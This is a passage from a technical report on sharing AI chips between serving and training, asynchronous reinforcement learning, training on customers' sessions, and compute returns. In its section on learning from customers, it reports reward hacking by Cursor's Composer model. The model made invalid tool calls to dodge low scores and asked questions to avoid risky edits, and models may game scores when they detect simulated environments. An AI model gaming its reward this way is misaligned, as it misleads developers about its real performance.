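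Compared with keeping all 278 servers on inference around the clock, this freed an average of 51.25 servers, or 18% of the peak number. Their 410 chips provide 9,840 chip-hours a day. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, enough for a small experiment every night. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes almost 700 times as much compute, so the freed chips would need nearly two years.

The arrangement also lowered DeepSeek's reported cost of serving. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost was $87,072 a day, counting servers only while they ran inference. Running all 278 servers all day would have cost $106,752. With daily revenue of $562,027, the lower figure gives a profit of 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue. But this margin was theoretical, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) explains, because the calculation charges every token at R1's prices. In practice, V3 was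 cheaper, people used the website and app for free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. Discounts are another way to use idle chips, because they encourage customers to move work to quiet hours.

DeepSeek's figures count a server as busy whenever it is assigned to inference, so they miss shorter gaps in its use. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 24-hour record of Microsoft's traffic. The busiest minute had 1.7 times as many requests as the average minute that day, and within one five-minute period the busiest second had 4.2 times as many as the average second. The team also replayed a 24-hour record of production traffic on eight H800s running a model with 8 billion parameters, and the chips averaged 18.9% compute utilisation and 14.3% memory utilisation.

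That result depends on how many chips the researchers gave the model, and other researchers have measured less idle capacity. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix used about 60% of its capacity on average. In *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed traffic from another coding service on a single chip and measured 64% utilisation. Half of the idle periods they counted lasted less than 2.6 seconds. A developer can move a server to other work overnight, but needs a different method to use gaps this short.

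### Handing over whole machines

The simplest way to share chips is to stop serving customers on a machine and give it to another job, but it is hard to get the machine back in time when customers return. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to start GLM-5.2, a model with 373 GB of weights, on a server with eight H20 chips. Starting from nothing took 244 to 277 seconds, far longer than a customer will wait for an answer.

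ModelLess, a system from the Chinese company Ant Group, shortens this by keeping the weights in the server's ordinary memory while another model uses the chips. Moving GLM-5.2 off the chips then takes about a second, and moving it back takes three to four. To estimate how much chip time this could free, Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to rarely used models on 1,100 chips. If ModelLess lent out a model's chips after 60 seconds without a request and could return them in five seconds, about 38% of all chip time was available to lend, equivalent to 417 chips running full time. If returning the chips took four minutes, less than 8% was available, because too many requests would time out.

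The 38% is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that there is always other work for a free chip and that all the chips running a model become idle together. It also requires only that most requests are fast and few time out. If no more than 1% of a model's requests may wait for chips to return, only about 15% of chip time is available, even if the chips return in five seconds.

The borrower is also interrupted often. Under the 60-second rule, customers' requests reclaimed each chip about 99 times a day, and the median loan lasted 62 seconds. Loans of more than an hour were rare but made up 59% of the lent time. So that interrupted work isn't lost, ModelLess can save a borrower's unfinished requests to ordinary memory and resume them later. In a four-hour test on one server, this produced 22% more output than restarting the interrupted requests from the beginning.

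In that test, a small search model served customers and GLM-5.2 worked through a queue of requests whenever the chips were free. The chips were computing 51.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% when the search model ran alone. Customers' median wait for the first token was 176 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% waited at least ten seconds. Shi and colleagues ran each version of the test only once. They have not yet tested end to end the part of the system meant for reinforcement learning.

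A developer's main model never goes a whole minute without requests, so the 38% figure does not apply to it. But when demand falls, the operator can move the remaining requests onto fewer servers and free the others, as DeepSeek does at night.

Training is harder to run on borrowed chips than inference because it needs more memory, including space for the error calculations and the optimiser's records for every weight. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system in which eight chips can each run a separate inference copy, but training the same model takes two chips per copy, so training can't use a single free chip until a second is available. Some training software can add chips one at a time once it has enough memory to start, while other software can add them only in groups that are each large enough to hold the model.

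### Running both jobs on one chip

To use gaps of a few seconds, a chip must already have both jobs in its memory, which leaves less space for each. Shi and colleagues calculate that keeping GLM-5.2 loaded as a second model would take about 47 GB of the 141 GB on each of eight chips. That is a third of the memory, most of which would otherwise hold customers' key-value caches. The server would then have room for fewer agents with long histories, even while the second model was idle.

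Chen and colleagues avoid most of this cost in DeltaServe, which fine-tunes a model on the chips that serve it. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a table of weights W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and B and A are each 16 numbers wide, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training and customers' requests use the same copy of W.

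The forward pass on a training text is the same calculation as processing a customer's prompt, so DeltaServe puts both in one batch. Before each step, it predicts how long the batch will take and adds training text only if the customers' requests will still meet their deadlines. The backward pass runs as a separate program. After every layer, it checks whether a new prompt has arrived and, if so, pauses until the chip has processed it.

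Chen and colleagues tested DeltaServe, which serves customers and fine-tunes on the same chips, with Llama 3 8B on four A100s and 20 minutes of recorded Nutanix traffic. DeltaServe trained on 1,418 tokens per second, 39% more than a system with three chips for customers and one for fine-tuning. Every request met its targets of 400 milliseconds for the first token and 120 milliseconds for each later token, but the average request took 45% longer to finish. In a test with long, heavy bursts of requests, however, the average request finished 20% sooner than in the divided system, because all four chips could serve the burst.

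DeltaServe can adapt the current model to new data, but it does not build a successor. A model with different weights could not share W, and training all of its weights would take far more memory than training a LoRA addition.

Chips used for training can also serve customers while they wait for data from one another. Lv, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SpecInF* that this waiting took nearly 30% of the time in one training job on four chips. They filled such pauses with requests to small models, which ran at 23% to 84% of their speed on a dedicated chip, while training kept roughly its normal speed. The models were small enough to fit in the memory that training left free, so the method would not work for a frontier model that fills several chips.

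### Borrowing serving chips for rollouts only

A developer can also train on separate chips and borrow serving chips only for rollouts, the recorded attempts at tasks that reinforcement learning uses to improve a model. Rollouts need only inference, and they accounted for more than 70% of the time in the jobs Gao and colleagues measured.

Rollouts also tolerate interruptions better than training does, because losing a chip during a rollout affects one attempt, while losing one during training can interrupt a whole step (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). *RLBoost* (2025) therefore sends rollouts to cheap chips that their owner can reclaim at any time. It collects the output token by token, so that another chip can continue an interrupted answer. Training ran up to 1.97 times as fast as on reserved chips alone, and cost efficiency improved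 by up to 49%.

But the model changes after every training step, so each borrowed chip repeatedly needs new weights. Serving chips are often in a different data centre from the training chips, and the connection between the two is much slower than the one inside a cluster. Gao and colleagues found that sending a model's weights to a serving machine could take up to 145 seconds, even over a fast link.

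### How ROSE shares chips with customers

ROSE, which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba described in May 2026, combines rollouts with running two models on one chip. It loads the model in training alongside the one that serves customers, and only one of them computes at a time. For each customer's request that is waiting for its first token, ROSE works out how much time is left to spare:

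slack = (arrival time + target wait) − current time − predicted time to read the prompt

Suppose the target is 500 milliseconds, a request has already waited 100, and reading its prompt will take 150. That leaves the chip up to 250 milliseconds of slack for rollouts. ROSE makes a similar calculation for requests already receiving an answer, and it uses the smallest slack of any request.

ROSE also reserves some of the chip's memory, for example 20%, for sudden increases in demand. If customers' caches begin to fill the reserve, ROSE immediately halves the space for rollouts. It stops the rollouts that no longer fit, sends them to other chips, and does not restore the space until the next training step.

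ROSE sends only the weights that have changed. More than 95% of the weights stayed exactly the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. For a model with 32 billion parameters, sending only the changed weights cut the transfer from 96 seconds to 21 over a link of 200 gigabits per second, and from 584 seconds to 89 over a link of one gigabit per second. Most of the transfer happens while other work continues, so it adds at most 5% to training time.

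Gao and colleagues tested ROSE on H800 chips by training two Qwen3 models to complete tasks in simple simulated environments. The table shows the average increase in training throughput over systems with a fixed number of chips.

| System with fixed chips | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (a set number of attempts per step) | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| DAPO (extra attempts when needed) | 1.42 times | 3.31 times |
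| AReaL (rollouts continue during training) | 1.44 times | 2.69 times |

The largest gain came with DAPO, whose need for chips varies most. When every attempt at a problem gets the same score, the model learns little from comparing them, so DAPO tries more problems until it has enough with mixed scores. In one job, the attempts in a step reached 5.7 times the planned number. A fixed set of chips large enough to handle such a step quickly would be partly idle during most other steps.

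The systems in the table did not have the borrowed chips, however. The smaller model trained on 16 chips of its own and could borrow up to 16 more, while the larger had 48 and could borrow up to 64. The gains therefore show how much work the borrowed chips added, not that ROSE got more out of each chip. Extra chips also brought diminishing returns. Adding 16 borrowed chips to eight dedicated ones tripled the number of chips but made rollouts only 1.69 times as fast.

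A comparison with an adapted version of RLBoost is fairer, because both systems had extra chips. ROSE finished rollouts 1.20 times as fast as RLBoost for the smaller model and 1.26 times as fast for the larger, although for the larger model it could use twice as many extra chips as RLBoost. The number of extra chips RLBoost had varied with the market for spare capacity, and it lost about 7% of chip time to restarting work after chips were withdrawn, while ROSE lost less than 1%.

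### What customers notice

ROSE met its latency targets in the main tests. With the smaller model, 99% of requests received their first token within 338 milliseconds, against a target of 500, and later tokens within 136 milliseconds each, against a target of 150. When Gao and colleagues doubled the customer traffic, the figure for later tokens rose to 150.1 milliseconds, just over the target, and rollouts took 15% longer.

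These targets are loose for a commercial service. A token every 150 milliseconds is fewer than seven per second, and the larger model's target of 450 milliseconds is about two. A service that promises 35 tokens per second has only 29 milliseconds for each, which leaves much less slack for rollouts. ROSE might still find idle time when few customers are using a chip, but its gains would probably be smaller than those measured.

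Gao and colleagues also tested handing over the whole chip, using a different system from ModelLess. With the smaller model, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 1.1 seconds for their first token, over twice the target. Shi and colleagues accept such waits because large models leave too little memory for ROSE's approach. At two bytes per parameter, ROSE's larger model takes up 16 GB of the 80 GB on each of four chips, and frontier models are many times larger. An operator therefore has to choose between slower responses after idle periods and a permanently smaller cache. Handing over whole machines seems better suited to large models that get little traffic at night, and ROSE to smaller models with constant but uneven traffic.

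### Why pre-training needs its own cluster

None of these systems pre-trains a large model on borrowed chips. Pre-training is one calculation spread over thousands of chips, which must combine their results at every step before any can continue. Lv and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. DeepSeek's whole service used 2,224 chips at its peak in February 2025, and only some of those were free at night.

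Chips are also rarely idle at the same time. When Liu and colleagues replayed four days of coding traffic on four copies of a model, no more than 20% of the idle time overlapped. The more chips a job needs at once, the less of their idle time it can use. A rollout that needs one chip can start as soon as that chip is idle, but a pre-training step that needs 10,000 has to wait until all of them are.

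The connections between data centres are a further obstacle. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at two sites. If each of the 1.6 trillion weights needs a two-byte update, one exchange is 3.2 terabytes, which takes about two minutes over a link of 200 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could process a batch of 50 million tokens in under four seconds, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting for updates. ROSE's method of sending only the changes would help little because, as Gao and colleagues note, updates in conventional training are rarely so sparse. Once more than about 20% of the weights change, listing the changes starts to cancel the saving. Developers can build faster links or combine results less often, but they still have to keep the chips at both sites available for months.

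The developer could not easily take chips back from such a run to serve customers either. Removing one group of chips for a busy afternoon would interrupt the current step for all the others, and the run would continue more slowly until the group was returned. A developer therefore has good reason to reserve a cluster for pre-training and share the rest of its chips.

Most research compute could still be shared with customers, since final training runs took only about 10% to 23% of it at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Rollouts, synthetic data generation and small experiments can use a few chips at a time and stop when customers need those chips. But using idle chips for research still has an opportunity cost if the developer could sell those hours at a discount, or to customers whose work can wait until morning.

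## How do running copies help to train the next version?

Copies of a model help to train the next version mainly by producing rollouts for reinforcement learning. Some chips run the copies, other chips train the model on the rollouts, and the copies then receive the new weights. Each version may be only minutes newer than the last, and the model that goes on sale is the result of hundreds or thousands of these updates.

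### From an attempt to a weight update

The coding company Cursor trained its model Composer 2 this way, using infrastructure from Fireworks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks describes a rollout as a complete working session. A copy receives a task, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over perhaps 50 turns, and the session gets one score at the end.

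One score on its own does not show whether an attempt was better than usual. Copies therefore make many attempts at the same task, perhaps 16 or 128, and the training program compares them. The widely used algorithm GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training step adjusts the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to that attempt's advantage.

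Federico Cassano of Cursor points out that rollouts should in theory need only a third as many chips as training, or a quarter of the total, because generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on it. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice rollouts take 50% to 80% of the time in each step. Part of the gap comes from low utilisation of the chips generating text, and part comes from waiting.

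### Waiting for the slowest copy

In a synchronous loop, the copies finish a whole batch of rollouts, the trainer updates the weights, and the copies start again with the new version. Every rollout then comes from the version in training, which keeps the mathematics simple. But if the copies and the trainer run on separate chips, one group of chips is always idle. Dzhulgakov estimates that this wastes about half of the capacity.

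An asynchronous system keeps both groups busy. Copies go on producing rollouts with the weights they have, and the trainer takes finished rollouts as they arrive. Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, compare the time per step:

- synchronous time = rollout time + training time
- asynchronous time ≈ the longer of the two

If each stage takes 10 minutes, a step takes 20 minutes in the first system and 10 in the second. Under these formulas, the second system is at most twice as fast, and the gain is smaller when one stage takes longer than the other.

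A synchronous system can avoid much of the idle time by using all its chips for rollouts and then all of them for training. But it still has to wait for the slowest rollout, and the longest rollouts can be more than 20 times the median length. Extra chips do little to shorten that wait because each token depends on the ones before it.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, derive upper limits on the time per step that include this wait. Suppose each step needs N rollouts and the developer has M groups of chips. Writing a rollout takes one group g minutes on average and L minutes at most, and training on it takes t minutes. Then

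- synchronous limit = (N ÷ M) × (g + t) + L
- asynchronous limit = (N ÷ M) × (g + t) + L ÷ (K + 1)

K is the maximum number of updates by which the weights used to generate a rollout can lag behind the version in training. A larger K allows more rollouts to be in progress at once, which spreads the wait for a slow one over K + 1 steps. The second formula also assumes that chips are divided in the best way between generating rollouts and training.

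The table uses invented numbers. Each step needs 512 rollouts and 1 minute of training. A rollout takes 2 minutes to write on average and 20 at most.

| Groups of chips | Synchronous | Asynchronous, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 44 minutes | 34 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 256 | 26 minutes | 16 minutes | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |

With four times as many chips, the synchronous loop is only 1.7 times as fast, because the rollout still takes 20 minutes. The asynchronous system with K = 2 is 2.4 times as fast. Large developers therefore have the most to gain from asynchronous training.

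Lu and colleagues found that ROLL Flash trained an 8-billion-parameter model 7.6 times as fast on eight times as many chips. In one arrangement, a lag of K = 1 raised throughput by 28% over the synchronous loop and K = 2 raised it by 64%, but higher values added nothing.

### How old can a rollout be?

The number of updates between the copy that wrote a rollout and the version training on it is the rollout's staleness. Asynchronous systems usually limit it:

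v(θ) − v(w) ≤ K

where θ stands for the weights in training, w for the weights that wrote the rollout, and v for the version number. If the trainer has reached version 8, a rollout from version 7 has a staleness of 1 and one from version 5 has a staleness of 3. With K = 2, the trainer could use only the first.

Even a permitted rollout is slightly out of date, because the newer version would not have written the same text equally often. The training program corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token:

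r = probability of the token under θ ÷ probability of the token under w

If the older version gave a token a probability of 10% and the newer one gives it 20%, the ratio is 2. The token counts double because the newer version would have chosen it twice as often.

This correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much. The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens is just 1% more likely under the new version, the product is about 21,000, and a single rollout could dominate the update. Training programs therefore clip the ratios, often limiting each token's to a range such as 0.8 to 1.28.

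*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses how fast training of this kind improves a model. Clipping large ratios makes the updates less erratic but also biases them, because the rollouts no longer count as much as they should. As staleness grows, more ratios reach the limit and the bias increases. Raising the limit reduces the bias but makes the updates more erratic.

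Rounding errors cause a similar problem even when both versions are the same. Chips add numbers in a different order when generating text than when training, which gives slightly different probabilities. Dzhulgakov explains that in a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can make the router pick expert 7 during generation and expert 9 during training. The trainer would then adjust an expert that had no part in the answer. Cursor and Fireworks avoid this by recording which experts each token used.

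Training can fail completely when the correction is too weak. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python. With standard GRPO, the model's performance collapsed after about 160 steps. Training became stable when they ignored every token whose ratio fell outside a fixed range of 0.7 to 6.

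They also stopped comparing groups of attempts, because the finished attempts in a group grow stale while the slowest is still running. Their method uses one attempt per task and a second model to predict the expected score. Training ran stably for about 1,000 steps. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, the model's score rose from 23.0% before training to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the stricter rule. Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

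Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found no lasting loss of accuracy with standard GRPO, even at K = 8. But they tested a smaller model whose answers averaged about 2,000 tokens, while Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128,000 tokens with many calls to outside programs. So a lag that is harmless for short mathematics answers may be too long for agents.

### Where staleness builds up

A rollout can become stale while a copy is writing it or while it waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Suppose a copy writes an entire rollout with version 10. The trainer has reached version 12 when the copy finishes, and version 17 when it uses the rollout. Two updates of staleness come from writing and five from waiting.

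If copies produce rollouts faster than the trainer can use them, the trainer is already working at full speed, so a backlog only makes its data older. Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards the surplus. If 150 finished rollouts are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third of them. It starts with those that have waited longest and those that were generated over many model updates and whose tokens' probabilities have since changed a lot.

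In a timing test on six chips, one update took 97 seconds with the synchronous loop, 26 with an unfiltered asynchronous system and 28 with PACE. But the unfiltered system learned less from each update. A model with 8 billion parameters reached a best average score on six mathematics tests of 36.3% with the unfiltered system, 41.1% with the synchronous loop and 41.3% with PACE. For a smaller model that could run code as it worked, the scores were 29.2%, 45.1% and 47.9%, in the same order.

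Counting updates per hour exaggerates the benefit. PACE cut the time per update by 71%, but it cut the chip time needed to match the synchronous loop's accuracy by only 47%. Discarding rollouts also wastes the computation that produced them. A developer with a permanent backlog of rollouts might do better to move some chips from generating them to training.

### Recent training systems

The table compares each of four systems against a synchronous loop running on the same number of chips. The figures measure how fast the systems process rollouts or complete updates, not how fast the models improve.

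| System | Model size (parameters) | Chips | Speed compared with a synchronous loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLL Flash, October 2025 | 8 billion | up to 128 | up to 2.24 times on reasoning, 2.72 on agent tasks |
| DORA, April 2026 | 32 billion | 128 | 2.12 times |
| DORA in production | about 500 billion | 4,096 | 2 to 4 times |
| PACE, September 2026 | 4 to 30 billion | 6 in the timing test | 3.4 times |
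| AsyncOPSD, October 2026 | 1.7 to 8 billion | 8 | 1.96 to 2.25 times |

DORA, from the Chinese company Meituan, handles long rollouts still unfinished when new weights arrive. Some systems switch a copy to the new weights mid-rollout. The copy must then reprocess all its earlier text, because the old key-value cache no longer matches the weights, and the finished rollout contains text from several versions of the model. DORA instead keeps several versions running at once. Older copies finish their rollouts while new tasks go to the latest version, and DORA reassigns chips to that version as the older copies run out of work.

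On 128 chips, DORA was 2.12 times as fast as the synchronous loop but only 1.11 times as fast as switching weights mid-rollout, so that simpler method provides most of the gain. Hu and colleagues also found that the model learned somewhat more slowly with K = 3 than with K = 1. They compared DORA only with Meituan's own synchronous system for the 500-billion-parameter model, because testing every alternative at that size would have cost too much.

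AsyncOPSD trains a model on its own better-informed predictions. One copy attempts a problem, while the same model, also given the worked solution, acts as the teacher. Training moves the first copy's predictions towards the teacher's, token by token. In *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that the asynchronous version was 2.12 to 2.31 times as fast with no limit on staleness, but the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 63.6% to 62.3%.

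They then set K = 6 and gave less weight to tokens about which the teacher was uncertain. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, and the system was still 2.25 times as fast as the synchronous one. Writing and training at the same time accounted for only part of that speedup. The asynchronous system also wrote 32 answers per chip at once instead of four, and it sent out new weights more efficiently.

The two stages can also overlap without any staleness. Lu and Luo's trainer starts processing rollouts as soon as the first ones finish. It saves up the changes and updates the weights only after processing the whole batch, so every rollout in a batch comes from the current version. This roughly doubled throughput in their tests, though copies that finish early must still wait for the slowest before starting the next batch.

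Sending out the weights takes time too. Composer 2's weights are about a terabyte, and the trainer produced a new version every 5 to 15 minutes. The model's copies ran in clusters around the world, including on serving chips borrowed when customers were using them least. Like ROSE, Fireworks sent only the changes, in a file of about 50 gigabytes, a twentieth of the full size. Delivering that file in a minute takes a connection of about 7 gigabits per second, compared with about 133 for the complete weights.

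### Learning from customers

All of these systems train on prepared tasks, but copies that serve customers also produce a record of real work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses this record to train Composer. The main advantage is realism, since a developer can build a good imitation of a programmer's computer, but imitating the programmer is much harder. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and may then raise its score with tricks it would not use in ordinary work.

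Cursor begins each training cycle with billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current version. It converts customers' reactions into scores, calculates new weights and tests them for unexpected faults. If the tests go well, Cursor releases the new version to customers. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all of the data comes from the version that Cursor is updating.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different customers different versions. With the improved model, the agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses were also 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of improvement in qualities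 that customers do not react to immediately, such as how easy the code will be to maintain.

Training on customers' reactions also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Cursor at first discarded any session in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided low scores. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

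The second case was harder to spot. Part of the score depended on Composer's edits, and code it had not written could not lower the score, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but the scoring did not discourage asking too often. The share of sessions with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real customers than in a simulation, because customers notice when their work isn't done. That is true only if the score reflects their dissatisfaction. In both of Cursor's cases the score did not, and the company's engineers had to find and correct the fault.

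Real-time training also has practical limits. A customer's task normally gives one rollout instead of 16 or 128, so there is no group of attempts to compare. Poor attempts go to customers, whereas in a simulation they only waste some chip time. Cassano calls the method inefficient, because each update needs a very large batch and leaves training chips idle for long periods. Simulated training, with steps of 5 to 15 minutes, can make 20 to 60 updates in the five hours that one real-time cycle takes. Real-time training also cannot create a good model from scratch, since nobody would use a bad one for long enough to train it.

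Longer tasks will slow the cycle further. Customers now usually react within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets feedback only at the end. That feedback should be clearer, because the customer is judging finished work.

Privacy and ownership restrict what a developer can use. A coding session may contain trade secrets, personal data or code that belongs to someone else, and models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training text. Many business contracts therefore forbid training on customers' data, and some consumer services let people opt out. A developer can delete a stored conversation on request, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

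### Hinton's case for shared learning

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers the ability to pool experience a basic advantage of digital minds over biological ones. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, through teaching, but Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical models can each study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, he concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

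The averaging does work as Hinton describes. Suppose m copies start with the same weights w, and each calculates from its own equal share of the data how the error changes with the weights. If these results are g₁ to gₘ and s is the size of the training step, then

new weights = w − s × (g₁ + … + gₘ) ÷ m

When copies with the same weights each process an equal share of the data, the average of their updates is exactly the update that one copy would make after processing all the data itself. Large training runs already work this way. If each copy first made many updates of its own, their weights would diverge, and the average would no longer match the result of one training run on all the data.

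CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. Sending a trillion bits as text would take a copy about 37 years at 50 tokens per second, since a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. But the amount learned can be much smaller than the amount exchanged. If a long rollout is scored only as a pass or a fail, the score adds at most one bit of information about how well the attempt went, even if the trainer then adjusts every weight.

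Hinton's description fits training better than it fits the copies that customers use. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, objects that these copies do not learn in real time. A chatbot that seems to remember a customer is usually reading stored text from earlier conversations. The article's other objection is that one server's data might call for raising a weight while another's calls for lowering it. This objection is weaker, because ordinary training resolves such conflicts at every step by averaging.

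In practice, developers pool their copies' experience differently from how Hinton describes. A central trainer, rather than the copies that write rollouts, calculates the weight changes. The copies send it their text, and it sends the same new weights back to all of them. One reason is that training takes much more memory than inference. Another is that rollouts are much less data to send than weight changes. A rollout of 50,000 tokens, with the probability of each token, is about 0.3 megabytes, while a full set of weight changes for a model like Composer 2 could be a terabyte.

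The result is still close to what Hinton has in mind, since every copy eventually gains from what the others did. This takes minutes in reinforcement learning and about five hours at Cursor. For most models on sale, customers have to wait for the next release, which took sixteen weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

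## Why might doubling the computing power more than double the output?

A developer that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of its current model, which should do about twice as much work. It can also train the successor with twice as much compute, and a better-trained model gets more done with the same inference compute. Once the successor is ready, the developer's output has more than doubled. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) conclude in *Train once, deploy many* that AI has increasing returns to scale.

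Economists have long made a similar argument about ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, whereas people who share a building each have less space as more move in. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* credits this insight to the economist Paul Romer and explains that an economy with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many goods by known methods and also do more research, which makes every worker more productive. A model's weights are like ideas because any number of copies can use them, a comparison that *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also makes. Human workers benefit only from new ideas, but AI systems also benefit from copying, so Erdil and Besiroglu find increasing returns much more plausible when AI systems do most of the work.

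### Deriving the formula

Let f(T, I) be the output, such as lines of code of a certain quality, that a developer gets from T units of training compute and I units of inference compute. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions:

- **Proportional output.** Twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute.
- **A constant trade-off.** For any number x, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ). If c = 1, a developer that uses a tenth as much training compute needs ten times as much inference compute for the same output.

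Setting x = T in the trade-off gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). Because output is proportional to inference compute, this equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. Since g(1) is a constant,

output = constant × I × Tᶜ

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ. For c = 1, that is four.

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ for inference. Doubling only the inference compute doubles output, because twice as many copies are running. Doubling only the training compute also doubles output, because each task takes half as much inference compute. Doubling both uses twice as much total compute and produces four times the output.

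The rate c is the ratio α/β in Erdil's formula for dividing compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's measurements put it between about 0.6 and 2, so doubling all compute would multiply output by three to eight.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation from recent trends. It estimates that inference efficiency improves about tenfold a year, roughly as fast as effective training compute grows, while inference compute grows 2.5-fold. A developer that used both gains to run more copies, without making them more capable, could run 25 times as many after a year. This matches the formula with c = 1. But effective compute also counts better algorithms, so extra chips account for only part of the increase.

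Developers can also get more compute for the same money as hardware improves. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, so a fixed budget buys twice as much compute after about two years.

### When the trade-off has a limited range

The derivation assumes that a developer can replace any amount of training with inference, which is unrealistic because no number of attempts by an untrained model will produce a working program. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the trade-off needs to hold only while the ratio of training compute to inference compute, T/I, stays between two limits, k₁ and k₂.

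The table shows an example with c = 1 and limits of 0.1 and 10. It starts with a large developer and shrinks both kinds of compute tenfold, keeping the ratio within these limits.

| Step | Training compute | Inference compute | Ratio | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Run a tenth as many copies | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Replace training with inference at the same output | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
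| Run a tenth as many copies | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

With ten times the compute, the developer produces a hundred times as much output.

For any c and any reduction by a factor h, the same steps give

f(T, I) = (k₂I/T) × f(T, T/k₂)
= (k₂I/T) × f(T/h, hᶜT/k₂)
= h^(1+c) × f(T/h, I/h)

The first line reduces inference until the ratio reaches its upper limit. The second replaces training with inference, which lowers the ratio to k₂/h^(1+c). This must not fall below k₁, so the largest allowed step is

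h = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(1+c))

In the example, this is the square root of 100, or 10. The article on Epoch AI's website gives the exponent as 1 + c instead of 1/(1 + c), apparently by mistake. An exponent of 1 + c would make h 10,000 in the example and reduce the ratio to a ten-millionth, far below the limit of 0.1.

The conclusion still holds after this correction because the ratio is the same after the steps as before them, so the developer can repeat them as often as necessary. If k₂ is only four times k₁, each round halves the compute instead of cutting it tenfold, but output still falls fourfold in each round. A narrow range therefore gives the same increasing returns as a wide one, provided the trade-off continues to hold as compute grows.

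Doubling the computing power cannot keep more than doubling the output forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a model cannot write an original token with less than about 1 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If c stayed at 1, eleven tenfold increases in training compute would reduce the computation needed for equally good output to that minimum. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore apply their argument only below some ceiling on training compute, beyond which more training no longer improves performance on the task. The ceiling differs from task to task, and they do not estimate how many times training compute can double before reaching it.

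### A toy economy in which chips make chips

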